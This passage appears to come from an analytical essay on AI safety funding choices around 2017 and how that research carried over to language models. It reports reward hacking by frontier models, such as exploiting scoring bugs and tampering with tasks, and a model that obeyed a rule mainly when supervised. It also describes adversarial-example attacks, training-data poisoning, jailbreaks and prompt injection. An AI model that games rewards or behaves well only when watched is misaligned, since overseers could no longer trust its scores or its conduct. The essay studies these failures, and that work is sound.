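Researchers in this area assumed that general AI would resemble the neural networks of the time and that developers would train it mainly by reward. Both assumptions were reasonable after deep reinforcement learning's successes in Atari games and Go.

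Some of this work depended much more than the rest on the kind of AI being built. The proof about interruptions relied on Q-learning's update rule. The reward model needed only outputs that people could compare, such as robot movements or sentences, and a logic-based planner could also have pursued a learned reward. A funder at the time could have expected work on learning from comparisons to carry over to other kinds of AI more often than results about Q-learning.

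The central estimate for the end of 2017 was a 40 per cent chance that the first general AI would be a single deep-learning system. Suppose a funder also thought that such a system had a 60 per cent chance of being trained mainly by reward. Ignoring other paradigms, a result useful only in that case would be worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of its full value. If the result kept half its value for deep-learning systems trained in other ways, it would be worth 0.32.

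Christiano had already begun to test this kind of transfer in mid-2017, when he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried the method on a language model with an older network design than the transformer. A few people therefore saw before 2018 that language was an important place to try the method, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

Companies would have paid for some of this work anyway, so it probably depended less on other funders than formal agent theory did. The strongest reason to fund it early was that later safety methods might build on it.

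### Dewey's case for learning from people

In July 2017, Dewey had 75 per cent credence that other research was more promising than formal agent theory, mainly because of the prospect of AI that learns to reason from human data. Training usually rewards a network for its results, regardless of how it reaches them. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, so that each step matched what a person would do or approve of. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people endorsed.

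Dewey borrowed an argument from Christiano that the system would not need a perfect understanding of people. Even a crude model of human preferences would predict that users don't want the system to kill them. A system with a roughly correct model would also ask people what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, which would help it improve the model. Dewey added that a system could learn to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. If these methods had serious flaws, he expected at least some to show up in weaker systems, while researchers could still respond.

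Hardly anyone had worked on the approach, which kept Dewey's credence from being higher. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more capable than people, and some parts of formal agent theory might turn out to be necessary after all. He also relied heavily on Christiano's writing, so his estimate was not an independent endorsement of Christiano's approach.

The 2017 experiments supported only part of this case. They showed that people could train a network with little human effort by judging its visible behaviour, but didn't test whether people could judge its reasoning, or whether approving each step would lead to a safe decision.

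### After 2017: from games to language

Researchers first extended the method within games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined people's choices between clips with recordings of people playing.

OpenAI then returned to language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, which could already write fluent text, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations. They trained the model on the reward

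r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model during training, and ρ is the original model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer, that answer loses 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happened to score highly.

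After training on 5,000 comparisons, the new model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original's 86 per cent of the time. Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models had become "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some of the hired labellers may have checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60 per cent of four-way choices. Continuing to collect feedback during training helped, as it had in Pong, at least for summaries.

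*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported better results from a larger and more carefully collected set of comparisons. People preferred its models' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions better than GPT-3, the model it was based on. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests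 of bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not with human values in general.

By 2025, training chatbots on human comparisons was standard practice. Developers also used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning had become important again, but it now started with a network already trained on text.

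The guarantee about interruptions did not transfer in the same way. InstructGPT's training algorithm adjusts the policy directly, and Leike and colleagues had already noted that such algorithms lack Q-learning's guarantee. The result rests on a broad distinction between algorithms that learn about their own behaviour and algorithms that learn about the best possible behaviour. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that this distinction did not reliably predict how agents would adapt. The contrast between Rainbow and A2C is also of little use to somebody training a chatbot, but researchers have found a new use for the games themselves.

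### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the reward used in training while lowering the true reward. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from different developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. When asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. Dewey's argument relied on a better understanding of human wishes, but that understanding was not enough to make these models act on those wishes.

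Comparing related models gives some evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 per cent of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The comparison covers one family of models on one test, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

Learned rewards are also still easy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models preferred the good answer 68 to 84 per cent of the time, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model that learned from its own judgements of its stories began to insert stray non-English text into the stories.

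Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 gridworlds into text and tested language models on them. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth over one arrow, as the 2017 agents had. In the absent supervisor game, it averaged a visible reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13. However, it took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so it was not exploiting the supervisor's absence.

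Good scores could be misleading too. One model scored very well on the off-switch game because it treated the square that shut it down as an object to collect. The prompts also didn't tell the models what the games were for. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though another model reached 48 without the hint. So some of the apparent reward hacking was probably confusion about the task.

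Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are stronger evidence. Before training, four smaller models did badly at everything and showed no such gap between visible reward and hidden score. After reinforcement learning on the boat race, the two largest earned about 22 points of reward while their hidden scores stayed near zero. In the supervisor game, the largest model reached about 40 points of reward and a hidden score of about 25. It seems to have learned to avoid the forbidden square mainly when the supervisor was present, the failure the game was designed to detect. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration and showing the models more of their past moves. None of these solved the problem, because the models found an easy source of reward so quickly that they never tried the safer route.

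### Whether the transfer helped safety

Christiano defended his work on learning from human feedback in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people evaluate an AI's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because people can't judge every consequence and a system might behave well until it was too powerful to correct. But more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. He therefore argued that researchers needed a working version of the simple method before they could build the more ambitious ones or study how the simple one fails.

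Critics argued that the method had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous systems closer. One critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to the method, and estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many more people to try, and because the public had not realised how good language models already were.

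The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently not been trained with the same kind of method and behaved so erratically that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without the method had avoided some of Bing's faults. Bing is therefore weak evidence about how much the method mattered.

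Christiano and the critic disagreed less about how much ChatGPT had raised investment in AI than about how much it had sped up general AI. The critic estimated that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that the release had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. Both figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, and learning from human feedback was only part of it.

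Another objection was that the method hides problems by training models to look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models without this training, and that developers would otherwise have used cruder fixes. The gridworld results partly support the objection, because a model that avoids a forbidden square only under supervision would look safe to its supervisor.

Christiano also argued that other people would have developed the method once it became commercially valuable. If so, the early work did less harm and less good, because a high rᵢ reduces both, and the remaining benefit is having the method a few years sooner. The objection Christiano found most convincing was that most of the methods meant to build on learning from human feedback did not work well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models, so safety researchers could have left the basic method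 to others and spent those years on something else.

The formula for dividing a budget assumes that transfer rates lie between 0 and 1, so it leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm. A funder could have considered this possibility in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues wrote that overcoming the need for a well-specified reward "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Anyone who thought faster progress was dangerous had a reason to value the work less, but they had no good way to estimate how much less.

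## Machine-learning robustness and interpretability

Robustness researchers tried to stop learned systems from failing on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, or at least to detect such failures. Interpretability researchers tried to work out what a network had learned, which could help people predict failures. Before 2018 both groups mostly studied classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories.

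### How small changes fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a system give a wrong answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks misclassify photographs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks make these errors because they behave much like a weighted sum, in which many small changes can add up to a large one. Some other researchers instead blamed the complexity of deep networks.

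The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the input x with

x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss would rise as each pixel got brighter. The sign function reduces each of these rates to its direction, +1 or −1. The attacker therefore brightens every pixel where that increases the loss and darkens the others, all by the same amount, ε.

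Take a simple classifier that tells handwritten 7s from 3s. Each image has 784 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means 7. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and an image of a 7 scores 5. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the score falls by

0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8

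The new score is −4.8. With the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, the classifier goes from 99 per cent confidence in a 7 to 99 per cent confidence in a 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.35.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. If the weights were the same size as in the example, changing each number in a photograph of 150,000 numbers by 0.007 would move the score more than five times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues used a change of that size to fool GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier.

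On images of handwritten digits, a change of 0.25 per pixel caused one network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Neither combining twelve networks nor training on random noise helped much. A radial basis function network was wrong 55.4 per cent of the time, but with an average confidence of only 1.2 per cent. Such networks, however, were poor at recognising the same thing in varied forms.

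Adversarial training, which adds freshly altered images to the training data, worked better. It reduced the error rate on these attacks from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, although the network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4 per cent.

### Training against the worst case

A defence against one attack may fail against the next. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began by defining everything the attacker was allowed to do. They then trained the network to solve

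min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of allowed changes to the image, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than 0.3. The inner part finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss the most. The outer part adjusts θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the images.

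For example, suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3 under the worst attack, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training favours the first network, and adversarial training favours the second.

Because nobody can check every allowed change to an image, Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst one by taking many small gradient-sign steps and returning to the allowed range whenever a step went outside it. For a few images, they repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points and reached similar losses each time. This suggests that much worse attacks of the same kind are hard to find, but doesn't prove that none exist.

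| Images | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| Small colour photographs | 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The result on digits was impressive, but much remained to do on photographs. Training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, where a network of the same design reached 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. It also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small ones against strong attacks, the networks learned only to give the same answer every time.

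Even a perfect solution would protect a network only against changes in S. A classifier that withstands slight changes in brightness may still fail on an object photographed from an unusual angle, or on one that belongs to none of its categories.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier normally has to choose one of its categories, even for an image that fits none of them. It usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

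p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the score for category k. If one digit scores 5 and the other nine score 0, the first gets a probability of 94 per cent, whether or not the image shows a digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its top category got an average probability of 91 per cent.

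They nevertheless found a simple way to detect many unfamiliar inputs. The highest probability was often misleadingly large, but it was usually even larger for familiar inputs, so a program could flag any input whose highest probability was below some threshold.

To test this, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a classifier gave a higher top probability to a randomly chosen familiar input than to a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

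| What the network learned from | Unfamiliar inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten categories | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% |
| Messages from 15 newsgroups | Messages from five other newsgroups | 75% |
| Newspaper text, to label parts of speech | Text from blogs | 61% |

The detector did worst on blogs, which were the most similar to the training data. A safety researcher might worry about cases like this, where a new situation looks familiar but differs in an important way. Adding a network trained to recognise artificially distorted recordings raised the average result on a set of speech tests from 80 to 97 per cent. The test distortions differed from those in its training, so the network had learned more than how to recognise particular noises.

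The paper gave the problem its usual name, out-of-distribution detection. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the simple detector was still hard to outperform five years later.

### Early interpretability

Researchers can also use gradients to study a network. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to make a chosen neuron, one of the network's computing units, respond more strongly. The final image gave a clue to what the neuron detected. In GoogLeNet, early layers detected edges, and later ones detected textures, patterns and finally parts of objects (Google Research, *Feature Visualization*, 2017).

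A single generated image could be misleading about what a neuron responded to. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but when the researchers generated several different images, some had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur, and also to a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so individual neurons were not always the right units to study. Combinations of neurons might be better, but Olah and colleagues had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful ones.

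The method also shared a problem with adversarial attacks. If researchers let the image change freely, they usually got noisy patterns that excited the neuron but looked like nothing in real life. They could reduce the noise by shifting and rotating the image slightly at every step. Stronger restrictions made the images more realistic, but made it harder to tell which details came from the network and which from the restrictions.

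Olah and colleagues thought feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding of a neural network. It was a long way from determining whether a general AI had a dangerous goal, but it showed that people could learn something specific about a network's internal workings.

### How widely the work would apply

Researchers in deep reinforcement-learning safety mostly assumed that developers would train general AI using rewards. Robustness researchers assumed only that a system was learned and could fail on inputs unlike its training data, whether it classified images, predicted text or controlled a robot.

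The problem also affected models other than neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, altered images of digits to fool logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted pixels. The same images fooled a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions, 87 per cent of the time. They fooled a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between categories, 91 per cent of the time. Papernot and colleagues also fooled commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing inside them. After 800 queries, they built a substitute and used it to make images that fooled Amazon's classifier 96 per cent of the time and Google's 89 per cent.

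People can also attack a simpler system through its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2011 attack on a spam filter that counted words. The attackers got the filter to train on spam containing a whole dictionary, so it counted ordinary words as signs of spam and became more likely to block legitimate email.

The solutions applied to fewer kinds of AI than the problem did. The gradient-sign attack and feature visualization both need a system whose output changes smoothly with its input, and a decision tree's output does not. Adversarial training needs a model flexible enough to learn the more complicated boundaries between categories. The simple detector for unfamiliar inputs needs a system that outputs probabilities.

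The central estimates for the end of 2017 gave single deep-learning systems and collections of services a combined probability of 55 per cent. If all of these were neural networks, a robustness result that applied to any network would have an expected value of 0.55 of its full value, not counting any use under other paradigms. If there was a 60 per cent chance that such systems would be trained mainly by reward, and a result about reward kept half its value when they were not, the expected value of that result would be 0.55 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.44 of its full value.

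Robustness research therefore covered more possible kinds of AI than interpretability research did, but both depended mostly on neural networks. Both would lose much of their value if general AI came from explicit logic or brain emulation. Funding robustness protected a funder more against being wrong about how developers would train networks than against being wrong about whether general AI would use them. That protection was still useful, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested their detector on text and speech, so someone who thought text prediction might become important had a reason to support such work in 2017.

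Robustness research also left out part of the alignment problem. A system may handle every unfamiliar situation competently while pursuing the wrong goal. In that case, greater robustness could make it more dangerous. Interpretability might help if researchers could learn to recognise goals inside a network.

### Work that others were already doing

Adversarial machine learning was older than most alignment research. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) traced it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could fool a simple filter. The subject had a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2007, and an annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the two years before their paper on defending against adversarial examples and on related topics.

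The spending figures for AI safety leave out most of this research. If each of the 150 papers cost $50,000, mainstream researchers were spending $3.75 million a year, nearly ten times what safety funders spent on robustness in 2016. Including this in that year's safety spending would raise robustness from 8 to 49 per cent of technical work. If only a tenth of the mainstream work was relevant to general AI, the share would be 15 per cent. The size of the portfolio depends heavily on how much of this research would have helped with more advanced systems.

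If all the mainstream work was relevant and returns are logarithmic, an extra $100,000 grant for robustness would achieve only about a tenth as much as it would if safety funders were the only ones paying. Some of the grant would also replace funding from other sources. Mądry and colleagues had support from the US National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation, and Hendrycks and Gimpel thanked the chipmaker NVIDIA for donating processors. Neither paper's acknowledgements mention a grant from an AI safety funder.

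Companies had their own reasons to fund this work, such as keeping cars from misreading road signs and making malware detectors harder to fool. Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind MIRI's machine-learning agenda, made this argument in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020). He scored several areas by how neglected they had been in 2015, with 10 as the most neglected. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs got 5, interpretability 8 and formal agent theory 9. The scores are one person's judgement in hindsight, but they fit the evidence that commercial incentives were stronger for robustness than for theory.

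Critch scored robustness 1 out of 10 for its help in preventing human extinction, compared with 8 for interpretability. One reason for a low score is that companies may release a product as soon as it is reliable enough, so better robustness methods would lead to an earlier release without making the product much safer at release. This argument is weaker for failures that customers would not notice until a system became much more capable, because companies have less reason to fix those before release.

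Some topics in this line of research were also more replaceable than others. Dan Hendrycks later described adversarial robustness as well known in the wider machine-learning community, but in 2016 he and Gimpel called detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs "underexplored". Interpretability was newer still, although people had been making images to study networks since at least 2009 without any funding from AI safety donors. A funder was more likely to add something new by supporting interpretability or the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs than by supporting another defence against tiny changes to pixels.

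### Whether small grants could change careers

A grant can be valuable even if it pays for work that would have happened anyway. A professor who accepts money for AI safety may start to think about more advanced systems, attend safety conferences and recruit students who care about the subject. The FLI grants were partly a test of this idea.

There were some signs that the grants worked. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Sebastian Farquhar wrote that they had triggered growth in small technical projects, and that people trained on those projects might soon be available to larger centers. Percy Liang received an FLI award and later a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. Critch thought that robustness in reinforcement learning had become less neglected by 2020, partly because of the growth of AI safety.

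None of this shows what the researchers would have done without the grants. FLI chose people who were already interested enough to apply, and some may only have relabelled their existing work. The new projects might also have ended when the money ran out. Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the first academic grants would end.

A typical FLI project cost about $180,000 over three years. If it had a 5 per cent chance of moving somebody into alignment research for 20 years, it would add one year of research time on average, although someone else would have to pay their later salary. At a 1 per cent chance, each added year would cost $900,000 in grants. The case for small grants therefore depended on this probability, which nobody had measured.

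Publishing a clear list of problems could also attract researchers more cheaply than grants. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a reason for their work only four months after it appeared, so it had apparently influenced a project that no safety funder had paid for.

### After 2017

Language models brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it follows them instead of the user's. Attackers can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, but they can use gradients to choose which words to replace. Text that works against one model often works against others, as the altered digits did in 2016.

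In 2025 and 2026 developers defended their models by training them on known attacks, screening requests and answers with separate classifiers, and limiting what agents could do without approval. These measures made many attacks slower and more expensive, but skilled attackers still got through. The min-max approach is harder to apply to language than to images, because researchers can limit how much a pixel changes but can't list every message an attacker might send.

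Interpretability began as a very small field. In 2016, Google Brain's whole safety effort, including Olah's time, was equivalent to about half a full-time researcher. In 2020, Olah and others began publishing studies of how connected groups of neurons work together. This attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network became known as mechanistic interpretability. By one keyword count, papers on it rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

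Researchers have also made progress on the problem of the neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. They now train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the first network's activity into a much larger number of features, many of which have a clearer meaning than individual neurons. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it, and interpretability was among the methods that helped.

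By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in its pre-release model checks. One method, which converts a model's internal activity into readable text, detected signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified its situation as a test in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 per cent of real use. Developers need to know this because a model that can recognise tests might behave better in them than with users.

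## How funders chose and what limited them

Nobody decided how much the field should spend on each line of research. Companies chose how many safety researchers to hire, MIRI's supporters chose how much to give it, and the Future of Life Institute chose among the proposals it received. Open Philanthropy came closest to managing a portfolio, because it funded work in all four lines and explained its reasons in public. But it judged each grant separately, and it did not mention a target share for any line in those explanations.

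Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that nobody could be certain when transformative AI would arrive or what form it would take. Open Philanthropy's general policy was therefore to prefer work that would be useful in many scenarios, and it especially wanted more technically trained people to think about the risks. People can change what they work on as the evidence changes, so training them is a kind of hedge.

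### Supporting MIRI despite doubts

When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it had strong reservations about the research but was unsure of its own judgement. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy struggled to find people clearly qualified to assess the results. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because conventional funders were unlikely to pay for such work.

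Suppose a funder thinks a dollar for MIRI has a 10 per cent chance of doing 15 times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, and a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing. On average it does 1.5 times as much good, so a risk-neutral funder should give to MIRI. If the chance of success is 5 per cent, the average falls to 0.75 and the funder should give elsewhere. The argument is sound, but it depends on a small probability that the funder has no good way to estimate.

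Open Philanthropy also valued intellectual diversity. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were unusually likely and was pessimistic about general safety measures, so its staff might notice ways standard approaches could fail. Open Philanthropy guessed that safety researchers would do more good at the top AI laboratories, but it did not expect MIRI to draw many people away from them.

MIRI was also ready to use the money, because it already worked full-time on these risks and had room to grow. Karnofsky wrote that few AI safety grants were "shovel-ready" and that senior staff time was scarcer than funding at Open Philanthropy. A grant to MIRI required less work than starting a new group.

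Some of the reasons concerned past work. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved support for its early writing on how to give machines the right values, which went back to at least 2001. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. A funder who considered only expected future benefit would ignore both reasons, except to the extent that rewarding useful work encourages more of it.

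Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount that would best signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. This is an odd way to set a budget share, because the amount that best signals a view may not do the most good. But other donors were likely to notice the signal, so the size of the grant could also affect their giving.

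Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it increased its support after about one, to an average of $1.25 million a year. One reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher was enthusiastic about logical induction. Open Philanthropy also explained that it had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement. Earlier that year, Dewey had been ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand its work on formal agent theory.

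### Influence on a laboratory

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership, in which it would give $30 million for general support and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money paid for.

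Open Philanthropy justified the grant by arguing that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that a leading laboratory would then probably have far more influence over events than an organisation that only studied the risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. It hoped that a close relationship with one of them would increase safety work there, make such work more respectable elsewhere, and create better careers for the people who did it.

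Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. It preferred working closely with OpenAI to supporting "any particular line of research", because it thought this would help it respond to many possible situations. But its influence at OpenAI would be worth most if OpenAI or a similar laboratory built the first general AI, and much less if general AI came from brain emulation.

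Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, and that the real benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement. The grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed. The backers had not necessarily paid all of that money, so $10 million a year may have mattered more than the percentage suggests. But Hoffman and Open Philanthropy both considered the relationship more important than the money.

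Influence is also harder to evaluate than research. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but a board member can rarely show what colleagues would have done otherwise. Another risk was that general support could speed up OpenAI's work on making AI more capable.

### Growing the field

In July 2017 Dewey wrote that most of the value of Open Philanthropy's current funding for technical safety research would come from field-building, by which he meant increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. This helps explain grants that would look strange if their only purpose were to produce particular results.

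Open Philanthropy expected CHAI to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider it as a career. A well-funded center at a major university might also establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. Open Philanthropy's study of other fields suggested that successful philanthropists often funded new academic centers. It also knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Stuart Russell who was as focused on these risks.

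The CHAI grant was unlikely to replace other money. Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was intense and the decision was months away.

Open Philanthropy funded MILA mainly to interest its students in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or companies. Any who became interested in safety there would take that interest with them. Open Philanthropy let Bengio choose projects even though its advisers had reservations about parts of his research plan. It would probably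 not renew the grant in 2020 if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising.

Field-building sometimes conflicts with hedging across kinds of AI. Dewey thought formal agent theory was much less useful for field-building than other safety research, because few AI researchers supported it. A funder who wants to attract mainstream researchers will tend to choose problems they already respect, and in 2017 most of those were in machine learning. Researchers recruited this way can move easily between topics such as robustness and learning from human feedback, but they may be of little help if general AI comes from a completely different paradigm.

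One critic thought that funders also liked field-building because it let them avoid the difficult choice of a specific approach, which could turn out to be wrong. Dewey partly anticipated this problem when he wrote that field-building would work only if the research was among the most promising anyone could think of, which meant that a funder still had to choose between research directions.

### The Future of Life Institute's open call

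For its 2015 competition, FLI invited researchers to propose their own projects and asked a panel of experts to rank them, rather than choosing a few groups and investigating each one. Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. About 12 per cent of applicants won awards, which totalled about 7 per cent of the money requested by all applicants.

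Open Philanthropy added money to the competition partly because it thought it was "premature" to be confident about which research directions would matter. It wanted experts from varied backgrounds to work on different parts of the problem. In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute told applicants they did not need previous publications on the subject. The institute also aimed to fund work that government agencies and companies would generally not support, which means projects with a low rᵢ in the formula.

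FLI expected to spend very roughly 50 per cent on computer science, 35 per cent on policy, law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education, but the panel was free to depart from this split. The awards came fairly close to it, at about 54, 40 and 7 per cent respectively.

An open call can fund only people who apply and stay in the competition. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long application forms had led some strong groups to withdraw, and that this might partly explain why the winning projects included little deep learning. The competition was meant to widen the field's coverage, but it may have put off researchers working on deep learning, the most likely paradigm.

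The choice of judges also mattered. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won awards. Open Philanthropy believed these ten would probably have failed in the first round without his support, so he may have been responsible for about a tenth of the 37 awards.

Eighteen months into the projects, the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them, and that they would probably not have happened without the competition. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. If his judgements were right, about a third of the awards had clearly added something.

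The method also took a lot of work. Howie Lempel, who handled Open Philanthropy's part in the competition, helped redesign about ten budgets because Musk's donation had to be spent evenly over three years. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the time.

FLI had expected later competitions to focus on the areas that proved most successful. Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to organise a second call for proposals, limited to technical research.

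### Two smaller donors

A donor who writes as Larks began publishing annual comparisons of AI safety organisations in December 2016, after finding that nobody else had compared them. Larks read the year's papers, judged how much each one contributed and whether somebody else would have written it anyway, and compared the results with each organisation's budget. This method gives little credit to groups that are new or mainly train people.

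In 2016 Larks ranked logical induction among the most valuable work of the year, alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Larks was more confident in the usefulness of FHI's research than of MIRI's, because developers might reach general AI just by adding layers to a neural network. But hardly anyone else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. Larks gave to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and made a smaller donation to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group.

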